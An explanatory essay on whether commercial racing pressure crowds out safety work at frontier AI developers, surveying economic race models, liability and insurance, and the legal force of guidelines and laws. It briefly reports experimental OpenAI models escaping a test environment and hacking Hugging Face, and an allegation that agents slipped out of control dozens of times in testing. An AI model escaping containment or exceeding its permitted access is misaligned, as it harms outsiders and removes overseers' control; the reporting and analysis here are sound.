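# Commercial pressure and safety in AI development, and the record of international AI guidelines

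## What the question means and what would count as an answer

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Today these models write software, answer questions in almost any field and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Only a small number of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the group changes as the technology advances. Lawmakers tend to define it by cost and computing power. Analysts for the California State Assembly wrote that SB 53, a 2025 state law, targets developers of the most powerful and expensive models, who use an extraordinary amount of computing power.

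Frontier developers also do safety work. They test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, protect them against theft and attack, and study how to make them behave as intended. Sometimes safety work means holding a product back. All of it takes staff, chips and time that the company could put into a stronger model or an earlier release, so people inside and outside the industry worry that commercial pressure displaces it. *Crowding out* here means that safety work receives less effort, or a smaller share of effort, than it would without commercial pressure. Governments and international organisations have responded to this worry with principles, standards and laws, and a further question is whether any of these change what the companies do.

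### Why a company might spend too little on safety

AI companies lose more by delaying if being first brings a large advantage. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote in 2019 while at OpenAI, explains why it might. The first company can protect its lead with patents or secrecy, win customers who later find it hard to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. But the paper leaves the question open, because latecomers often do better than pioneers. They can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait until the regulations are clear. If being first brings little advantage in AI, companies have much less reason to hurry. They may also compete to stay ahead of one another year after year, with no final winner, in which case the incentive to hurry is strongest when the gap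 between them is small.

Investors are another source of pressure. An ordinary company's directors owe their shareholders a duty that can override their own judgement of the public good. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Twitter as an example in Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if its directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, he said, refusing his offer would have breached that duty because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Anthropic, which filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, is instead a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most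 of the board, and a company that the seven co-founders control holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* described this as insulation from investor pressure.

Commercial pressure can still reach a company whose shareholders cannot outvote its founders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raises the possibility that some investors will pay less for shares in a company that has to weigh other interests. A lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money for chips. The legal form permits directors to spend on safety at the expense of profit, but no charter fixes how much they will spend when the sums are large. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes if public benefit becomes costly.

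An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it, though the harmful kind matters most here. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, uses the textbook case of a polluting factory. Its owner counts wages and fuel but not the illness of the family living beside the smokestack, so the private cost of production is lower than the cost to society, and the factory produces too much. In AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point to systems that let users create sexual images of real people without their consent. The victims are often not the company's customers, so they cannot punish it by buying elsewhere.

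The problem grows with the size of the harm. A company can lose no more than it owns, so if a disaster would cost many times its total value, the company leaves most of that cost out of its calculations, even under a strict liability law. Rivals also harm each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies this idea to laboratories that share the risk of a catastrophe. Each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

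Externalities would exist even without competition, since a monopolist would still have reason to neglect harm to outsiders. Askell and colleagues describe how competition adds to the problem. When one company cuts its testing to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places worsen, which gives them a reason to cut their testing too. Once all have done so, they stand roughly where they started relative to one another, but with riskier products. This is a *race to the bottom*, in which rivals each lower their safety standards because the others do or may. A bad safety record is therefore not evidence of a race to the bottom if the company neglected safety for reasons of its own.

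Companies also have reasons to invest in safety. Customers may refuse unreliable products, victims may sue, and many employees would rather not work on something harmful. The net effect of commercial pressure could therefore go either way. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a provider that sells access to other firms, and finds that competition among those firms generally raises safety investment. The effect may also differ by type of danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should reward companies for preventing many kinds of accident, but not for work against rare catastrophes, because that work gives no dependable market advantage. If so, a company could spend more every year on preventing embarrassing errors while underfunding the research that matters most in a disaster, and a single figure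 for "safety" would hide the shortfall.

### Three claims behind one phrase

People who say that safety is being crowded out may mean that safety spending is falling, that its share of total spending is falling, or that it is growing more slowly than what the models can do. If a company's yearly budget rises from 100 to 300 while its safety budget rises from 10 to 15, safety spending has grown by half, but its share has fallen from 10 percent to 5. A company spokesman and a critic could both quote these figures accurately and still seem to contradict each other.

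Whether safety has fallen behind capability also depends on how much safety work the new models need, which neither figure measures. If a full round of tests and safeguards cost 10 for the old models and costs 30 for the new ones, which can operate computers unsupervised, then the company has gone from covering all of the work to covering half. But if the tools built for the old models also work for the new ones, and the cost has risen only to 12, then spending 15 is more than enough, even though the share has halved. Keeping the share constant wouldn't guarantee enough spending either. If the company had kept to 10 percent and spent 30, it would still have fallen behind if the cost of the work had risen to 60.

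Safety's share also depends on the total it is measured against. Gan divides a laboratory's computing power among serving customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. If serving customers took 50 of the invented company's original 100 and 225 of its later 300, safety received 10 of the remaining 50 and then 15 of the remaining 75, which is 20 percent both times. The company has more customers, but the balance between safety and capabilities research has not changed. A critic who correctly quotes the fall from 10 to 5 percent may therefore draw the wrong conclusion from it.

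The worry about a lag is the one that appears in the industry's own documents. Anthropic told prospective investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. David Hsu of the Wharton School, in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, took this as an acknowledgement that "capability could outpace safety". Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose what might go wrong and commonly list many risks, so this warning acknowledges a possibility but does not show whether a lag exists or how long it is.

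### The comparison nobody can see

Comparing the invented company only with its own past, as we have so far, cannot show crowding out. Under the definition, we need to compare what the company did with what it would have done without the pressure. Askell and colleagues include the same condition in their thesis that competition can lead companies to invest less in responsible development "than they otherwise would".

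If the company would have grown only to 120 without commercial pressure and spent 12 on safety, then pressure raised its safety spending from 12 to 15 but halved safety's share of the total, from 10% to 5%. Investors may have provided the money for safety staff only because they expected a race worth winning. If the company would instead have grown to 250 and spent 25 on safety, then pressure lowered both the amount and the share. The published accounts would show 15 out of 300 in both cases.

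For a claim about lag, the comparison also has to include the models the company would have built under less commercial pressure. The calmer company, with 12 to spend on safety, might have weaker models whose safety work costs only 12. It would then have no lag, even though its safety budget is smaller than the hurried company's.

"Without the pressure" is ambiguous. Gan separates the contest for a commercial prize from the harm that each laboratory's speed imposes on the others, and one can imagine removing either. Without the contest, a laboratory would gain nothing by beating its rivals, but it would still ignore much of the danger it creates for them. A common rule that served the laboratories' joint interest would deal with both problems, but it would still leave out the benefits to customers and the losses of everyone with no stake in the industry. The claim that companies spend less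 than they would without rivals is narrower than the claim that they spend less than society should want, and it could be false even if the broader claim is true.

Outsiders can rarely make the comparison because they cannot observe the same company both with and without commercial pressure. The leading developers have also all been competing at the same time, so none of them shows how a developer behaves without that pressure. Bengio and colleagues add that developers know what safety problems arose and how their models did in internal tests, but keep much of this information private, partly for commercial reasons. Even if developers disclosed everything, people would still disagree about what counts as safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company can record the cost as either safety work or product development.

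A second-best method is to compare one company before and after commercial pressure changes, for example when a rival releases a strong product or when the company goes public. Other things, such as income, the law and the models' abilities, change in the same months, so the researcher has to argue that none of them explains the difference.

### Guidelines, standards and rules

Documents on how AI developers should act differ greatly in legal force, and a document's title is a poor guide to its force. A *voluntary guideline* states expected conduct but carries no legal duty or penalty; lawyers also call it soft law. A *technical standard* is a detailed specification from a standards body, voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A *binding rule* is a treaty or law that creates legal duties for those it covers.

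| | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guideline | Nobody in law; signatories give their word | The signatories themselves, auditors they admit, outside researchers | Criticism and loss of reputation |
| Technical standard | Those who adopt it, or whose contracts or laws demand it | The company, its customers or a certifying body | Loss of a certificate or contract; a legal penalty only if a law requires the standard |
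| Binding rule | States that join a treaty; companies and people that a law covers | A regulator, prosecutor or court; for a treaty, whatever body its members create | Fines or court orders under a law; for a treaty, a breach of international law by the state |

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, explains that binding international instruments, such as treaties, are addressed to states, which must carry them out once they have completed the steps to join. A treaty normally affects a company only when the company's government turns it into domestic law. Readers can therefore infer little about a text's force on a developer from whether it comes from the United Nations, the OECD or a summit of leaders.

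Compliance with standards is voluntary under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, according to the US International Trade Administration. The agreement uses a separate term, technical regulation, for specifications that a government makes compulsory, so the same specification can be a standard in one country and a technical regulation in another.

An agreement can also include checks without penalties. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary guideline. They committed to four layers of safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, the accord sets no penalties.

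The *safety framework* shows how a text can move from one row of the table to another. It is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Usually it says that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, the company will add certain safeguards. Companies first wrote these policies voluntarily. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and update it every year. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, notes that the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for breaches of the law. Yet the analysts in Sacramento called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and said that it concentrated on transparency. A law can firmly bind a company to disclose its plans while setting few requirements for how safe those plans must be.

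### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models can show that rivalry would lower safety effort if companies and prizes were as the model assumes, and can identify which assumption produces that result. Estimating the size of the effect in real companies requires realistic numbers. Laboratory experiments come closest to the missing comparison because researchers can randomly assign people to a competitive or a calm condition, but the players risk a few dollars in a simple game and have no company to run. In other industries, researchers can study real firms, real accidents and real changes in competition or ownership, but they must then argue that an airline or a hospital resembles an AI developer in the respects that matter. A developer's policies and conduct show what it promised, what it did and in what order, but readers have to infer its motive. Insiders can describe motives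 because they sat in the meetings, though those who talk publicly may be unusual among their colleagues, and they too know only the company that did feel the pressure. A *compliance audit*, which scores conduct against the text of a promise or rule, can find that a company broke its word, but it takes other kinds of evidence to determine whether the promise was demanding enough and whether commercial pressure caused the breach.

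## Economic models in which rivalry lowers safety

Much of the economic work on AI races goes back to a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI comes into use. It succeeds with probability s, where s is the winner's level of safety, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

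A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is how much it minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The paper calls e "enmity", a term that suits hostile states. For companies, e can be read as the financial harm of losing, which is near 1 if the loser is shut out of the market and much lower if there is plenty of business for everyone.

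Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the runner-up by D. The paper gives the leader's safety in one line, as s = D/e, and the steps behind it are short. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up has to choose a safety level just below s − D. Its AI would then succeed with about that probability, so overtaking is worth s − D to it. If it holds back, the leader wins, and with probability s the runner-up gets 1 − e, which is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up is indifferent when

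(1 − e)s = s − D,

which gives s = D/e. If the leader took more care than this, the runner-up would cut its own precautions and win. Taking less care would only add danger, since the leader is winning already. Once D/e reaches 1, the lead is long enough for complete safety.

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If e rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent, although the teams are exactly as capable as before. The runner-up now gets nothing from letting the leader win, so it will accept a much higher risk of disaster to get ahead, and the leader has to lower its own safety to stop it. Halving the lead to 0.15 while keeping e at 0.5 also raises the risk to 70 percent.

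More surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, e = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give a 50 percent risk of disaster if no team knows any capability, including its own, and 67 percent if every team knows them all. With five teams, the risks are 80 and 83 percent. Teams without this knowledge take moderate precautions, but a leader that knows a rival is close behind drops most of its precautions.

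Adding teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. When skill matters far more than cutting corners (capabilities spread between 0 and 6, with e = 0.5), the risk falls from about 2 percent with two teams to about half a percent with five.

### Racing for a prize of negative value

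*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety, so work on speed crowds out work on safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

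In this model, fragmentation shifts resources towards speed even when the industry's total resources stay the same. If a government broke one developer into three and divided its chips among them, the three together would put more into speed than the original developer did, and AGI would be more dangerous when it arrived.

They also find that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though the expected value is negative. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe is a loss of 300 for every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. Building AGI is then worth 70 − 90 = −20, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it regardless, a firm that lets the rival win faces the same risk of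 catastrophe without the chance of a gain, which is worth −90, so it would rather win at −20. Dziuda gave the same reasoning in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, according to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers can put more into both safety and speed. Restricting chips could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. The economists also see merit in a publicly funded project that puts safety first, partly because private competitors might respond by taking more care.

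The article suggests that the model helps explain why some AI executives warn publicly about catastrophe and ask for regulation, yet still invest billions. Each might prefer a slower race but be unable to slow down alone. This explanation is plausible, and the model shows that the behaviour can be rational, but executives could have other reasons for it. An executive might think the danger is real and trust no other company to handle it, or might expect regulation to burden smaller competitors most.

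Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the argument furthest. In the example above, winning beats losing by 70. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 3,000 instead of 300, winning would be worth −830 and losing −900, so the difference would still be 70 because both sides suffer the catastrophe. Tan calls this the cancellation effect, and calls the conditions under which rivals deploy AGI despite an expected loss the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe enlarges that region because more deployments carry an expected loss and rivals still go ahead with them.

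The cancellation works only if the danger is the same whoever wins. Suppose that a rival would take more care if the firm stood aside, lowering the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe from 30 percent to 20. If the catastrophe is a loss of 300, letting the rival win is worth −60, and the firm still races. If the loss is 3,000, letting the rival win is worth −600 and winning is worth −830, so the firm stands aside. A large enough catastrophe therefore deters a firm whose restraint reduces the risk. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the opponent is accelerating by default. That distinction is fair, but it means that the bleakest result in this literature assumes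 the rival is already rushing.

Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm and making the winner share the prize. Liability would have to reach twice the loss that one player suffers. No company could pay nearly that much after a real catastrophe, but Tan expects the threat to deter unsafe deployment. Sharing the prize directly lowers the gain from winning, much as lower enmity between teams (e) does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

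### Separating the prize from the danger

These models show the direction of rivalry's effect on safety, but not its size. Gan tries to give a sense of the size, using numbers that describe a scenario and are not estimates of any real laboratory's abilities or of the true risk. Three laboratories start with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls this the takeoff period. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research. Safety research always receives 5 percent, and customers get the rest.

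In the model, safety knowledge accumulates with time, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower laboratory therefore knows more when it reaches each dangerous stage, but it also spends longer there. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all of them. If they survive, one laboratory wins half of the industry's final value, with better odds for those that arrive early, and the laboratories keep the other half regardless of who wins.

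Two of the headline figures are inputs to Gan's model. Gan took a takeoff period of 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to capability research, and adjusted the importance of arriving early until the model's laboratories chose that share. The model's results are its predictions of what happens when conditions change.

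| Condition in Gan's scenario | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one pace for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
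| Two laboratories race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In the model, laboratories can finish in 69 months with 0.06 percent of their computing power on research because installed computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, growing almost 3,000-fold over that period. It is unclear whether anyone would pay for that many chips in an industry that had almost stopped improving its product. The version with a 12-month limit is easier to believe, but in that version the risk falls only to 47 percent.

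To separate the contest from the shared danger, Gan works out how much danger a month's delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. (Danger here is a hazard that adds up over time, so a total of 0.12 means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.) Under a common rule the delay must remove only r, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. A racing laboratory requires

N × r + k × (N − 1) × p,

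where N is the number of laboratories, p is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and k is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning it. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each laboratory counts only one Nth of the danger its own speed adds. The rest of the formula is the pull of the prize. Gan's k is 0.075, which means that a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. With three laboratories and p = 0.5, the shared danger and impatience together come to 0.75 percent and the prize adds 7.5. A racing laboratory therefore turns down any month of delay that removes less than about 8.3 percent, a hurdle 33 times as high as the common rule's.

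Gan finds that removing the contest for the prize alone closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each laboratory is first made to count all the danger it creates, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, which leaves only 39 percent of the gap for the contest to explain. The two causes multiply each other, so whichever is removed first accounts for most of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65 percent. That share drops to 44 percent if the full-speed chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75, and the externality, the danger that laboratories don't count, is then the larger cause.

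### One firm's restraint, open publication and the White House Accord

If a single laboratory adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals slow from 50 percent to 35 percent and the risk falls from 75 percent to 57 percent. This is only 27 percent of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three, because the other two still create risk for everyone and still compete with each other. Gan finds that when one laboratory slows slightly, its rivals also slow if the prize is large compared with what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins, but speed up if it is small. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, since each would gain by breaking it. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, a commitment that rivals believe leads them to slow down too and can leave every firm better off.

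By the same reasoning, Gan predicts that the race will go on as before under the White House Accord, because the accord leaves each company free to choose its speed. Its audits might still push companies to do more safety work. In the model, if every laboratory had to raise safety work from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, racing laboratories would raise capability research to 75 percent and leave none for customers. The risk would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also set the pace.

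A drop of 21 percentage points would be worthwhile, and the model probably understates it. The laboratories' payoff excludes revenue from customers, so they give up all of it, which no real company would do. Gan also does not model how well the audits work. The claim that the accord will not slow the race is inferred from omissions in its text, and the companies' behaviour could still prove it wrong.

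Gan's other way to slow the race is for every laboratory to publish its capability findings at once. Nobody could then get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each laboratory would also speed up all the others with its research and bear all the danger it added. In the model, the laboratories then voluntarily slow to the pace the common rule would set. Armstrong and colleagues find that openness makes matters worse, but they consider teams that know how far ahead their rivals are and cannot copy their methods. Under Gan's proposal, teams could copy the published methods, so no one would have a lead.

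Gan acknowledges that in practice companies would publish late and hold some findings back, and that foreign rivals would read the rest. The model also includes only catastrophes in which a laboratory's own AI fails or escapes control. It leaves out people who might use published findings to do deliberate harm, who are the usual reason for keeping such findings secret.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

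Gan varied the model's inputs. The common rule remains much safer than racing if the full-speed takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, with a 4 percent chance of catastrophe over 84 months. It also remains safer if the full-speed risk is 25 percent, though the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The pace of the race is much more sensitive to the inputs. Halving the effect of an early arrival cuts capability research from 50 percent to 8 percent and the risk to 49 percent. Doubling it raises research to 95 percent, the most the model allows.

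The set-up fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, because no strength of contest then makes laboratories choose the assumed 50 percent. At low risk, this is apparently because impatience alone would push them past 50 percent, so the prize would not be needed to explain their choice. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, which is below the 11.8 percent threshold, but replies that a risk conditional on a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general one. That is reasonable, but the size of the contest's effect still depends on a number that nobody can measure.

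All of these models also fix the relation between speed and safety in advance. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams would have to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to work in the real world. If so, a team that neglected those kinds of safety would fall behind, and the model would apply only to precautions that don't help the product work.

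In Gan's model, safety receives 5 percent of computing power both in the race and under the common rule. Racing leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate before the dangerous stages. The model therefore supports the worry that safety lags behind capability, but it does not show whether companies cut their safety budgets. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues does address budgets, because the firms in it choose how to divide them.

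The assumption that the winner takes a single prize is also strong, and results change quickly when it is weakened. When Gan lowered the prize from half of the industry's final value to a quarter and left the contest otherwise unchanged, capability research fell from 50 to 8 percent and the risk from 75 to 49 percent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which models states instead of companies, likewise finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance is more likely to decide them. The danger therefore depends a good deal on how much a lead of a few months is worth in the AI market, which has to be estimated from data on customers and revenue because none of the models can determine it.

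*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which every player, not just one, ends up with a product. The products compete for a prize or, on another reading, for market share. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make it stronger. Beyond some unknown threshold, the technology destroys everyone. Since the least restricted product determines the danger, a player more cautious than the rest gives up strength without making anyone safer. All players therefore choose equally loose restrictions, and how loose these are depends on the player that values winning most.

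Adding rivals can then reduce the incentive to be reckless. If the loss from catastrophe is 1 and the prize is worth v, the incentive in Polborn's condition is proportional to (N − 1)v / (N(N + v)), where N is the number of rivals. For a prize worth half the loss, this expression equals 0.10 with two rivals and 0.07 with five, because in a larger field a small gain in strength is less likely to change who wins. The incentive is strongest with two rivals whenever the prize is worth less than the loss. If the prize is worth twice the loss, the incentive is stronger with three rivals than with two.

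A year later, Polborn and two co-authors found that adding firms increases danger in a model where firms divide a fixed pool of resources and only the first to finish wins. Gan found the same when each new laboratory brings its own chips. In all of these models, a single developer is safer than two rivals. Whether adding a fifth company to four reduces safety further depends on what the models assume about the market.

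In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, and in Gan's, laboratories keep the same research share throughout, so none can respond to a rival's observed actions. Two later papers model firms that can observe and respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that competition advances the technology only a limited distance. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes conditions under which evenly matched firms both pause.

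Finally, the players in these models know the odds of disaster. Even in Polborn's model, where the threshold is hidden, everyone agrees on how likely it is to lie at any given point. Real developers have no agreed figure. Polborn recalls that Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, would go ahead only if the chance of the explosion destroying the earth was below about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. An early hydrogen bomb test yielded two and a half times the calculated figure because the designers had thought one of the ingredients was nearly inert. If AI developers disagree as widely about the danger, the one that worries least would presumably act like Polborn's most reckless player and set the pace for the rest.

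## Economic reasons for firms to slow down or wait

A developer that cares only about its own profits still has reasons to be careful. If its work is careless, it can lose customers, face lawsuits and damage its reputation, and a large enough disaster would end its profits along with everyone else's. In several economic models, these reasons are strong enough that rivals slow down without a government forcing them to.

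### Customers, reputation and the courts

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* uses the example of several travel agencies whose chatbots run on the same AI model and sometimes give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes business from the others. Because part of each agency's gain is a rival's loss, together they spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model's supplier has a weaker incentive and may spend too little, because the agencies bear the cost of the mistakes and their fees return only part of what they gain from a safer model. Frontier developers are in the supplier's position whenever they sell access to other businesses. The paper's analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

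Large technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures as an advantage over competitors, presumably because buyers care about safety, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing responsibility for what AI systems do. But a bad accident can hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, compares such an accident to Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. The company that causes the accident bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation, and its rivals share the rest however careful they are.

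Pressure from customers does not protect outsiders. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which was harmed by a test rather than by a product it had bought. The law can still apply in such cases. California sued OpenAI in November, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. Anews' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports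 that British Columbia has also sued the company over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT.

Liability works properly only if the company can pay. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, calculate how large it should be. If a safe product earns the company 1 and gives customers a benefit of C, and an unsafe one costs society D, the right liability is D/(1 + C). This is less than the full harm because the company doesn't collect the full benefit. With a profit of $1 billion, a customer benefit of $1 billion and a harm of $100 billion, the company should owe $50 billion. In a simple choice between releasing the product and dropping it, the company would then release only if the chance of disaster were below 1 in 51, or about 2 percent, which is also the point where society stops gaining from the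 release. But a company that owns only $10 billion can lose no more than that, so it would release at any risk up to 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, since an insurer would owe some of what the company could not pay and would have a reason to inspect its precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours a specialised insurer that covers a few major developers for catastrophic risks, but expects none to form unless governments intervene. Insurance also leaves the company with less to lose, so inspections have to improve its precautions enough to offset its weaker incentive to be careful.

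Courts also need to know who caused the harm. If a fraudster uses an AI model to write convincing emails, the victims may never learn which model it was, in which case they cannot sue its developer. Strong liability can make causes harder to trace. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and there is evidence of this in cyber insurance. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. If that is true, other developers have lost the chance to learn from those incidents.

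### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Companies may also hold back because a disaster would ruin them. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September 2026, models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow at rate a as its own capability rises and shrink at rate b as its rival's rises.

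*Racing* means advancing at full speed whatever happens. Under *pacing*, two firms that are level advance at full speed until they reach the threshold, then move with it at speed g. If they are already above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, unless it is too far behind. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader does whatever benefits it most.

Take a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and g = 0.5, with future profits discounted at r = 0.15 a year. If both firms pace, each firm's profits grow by g(a − b), or 5 percent a year, without danger. If both race, profits grow by a − b, or 10 percent a year, but the firms face a yearly hazard h. For a firm now earning 1 a year, the two futures are worth

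pacing: 1/(r − g(a − b)) = 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10,

racing: 1/(r + h − (a − b)) = 1/(0.05 + h).

At a yearly hazard of 0.08, racing is worth 7.7, so both firms would be better off pacing. At 0.02, racing is worth 14.3 and both prefer to race. Racing and pacing are worth the same when the hazard is h = (1 − g)(a − b) = 0.05. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth a year, so it is the better choice only if the yearly hazard is below 5%.

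This comparison assumes that both firms do the same thing, but each decides alone. At 0.08, pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it, because speeding up would start a race worth less than pacing. Racing is also an equilibrium, so two firms that would both rather pace can keep racing. If the firms are level and only one slows down, the one still racing determines the danger, so the slower firm loses profits without making itself any safer.

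Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard exceeds (1 − g)a, which is 0.15 here. Above that level, a firm with a lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. This threshold is higher than the one for slowing together because a firm that slows alone gives up (1 − g)a of growth, while firms that slow together each regain (1 − g)b of that because the other slows too.

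| Hazard above the threshold | In the example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.05 | Racing is an equilibrium; permanent pacing is not |
| From (1 − g)(a − b) to (1 − g)a | 0.05 to 0.15 | Both are equilibria, so expectations decide |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 0.15 | Pacing is an equilibrium; racing is not |

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because firms give up less growth by waiting. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.08.

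Firms can also wait too long to pause. Models already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, and profits stop growing. At a hazard of 0.08, the paper's formulas imply that two evenly matched firms will pause only if the threshold will catch up with their models within about 2.3 years. If it will take longer, they keep racing, even in the equilibrium called pacing.

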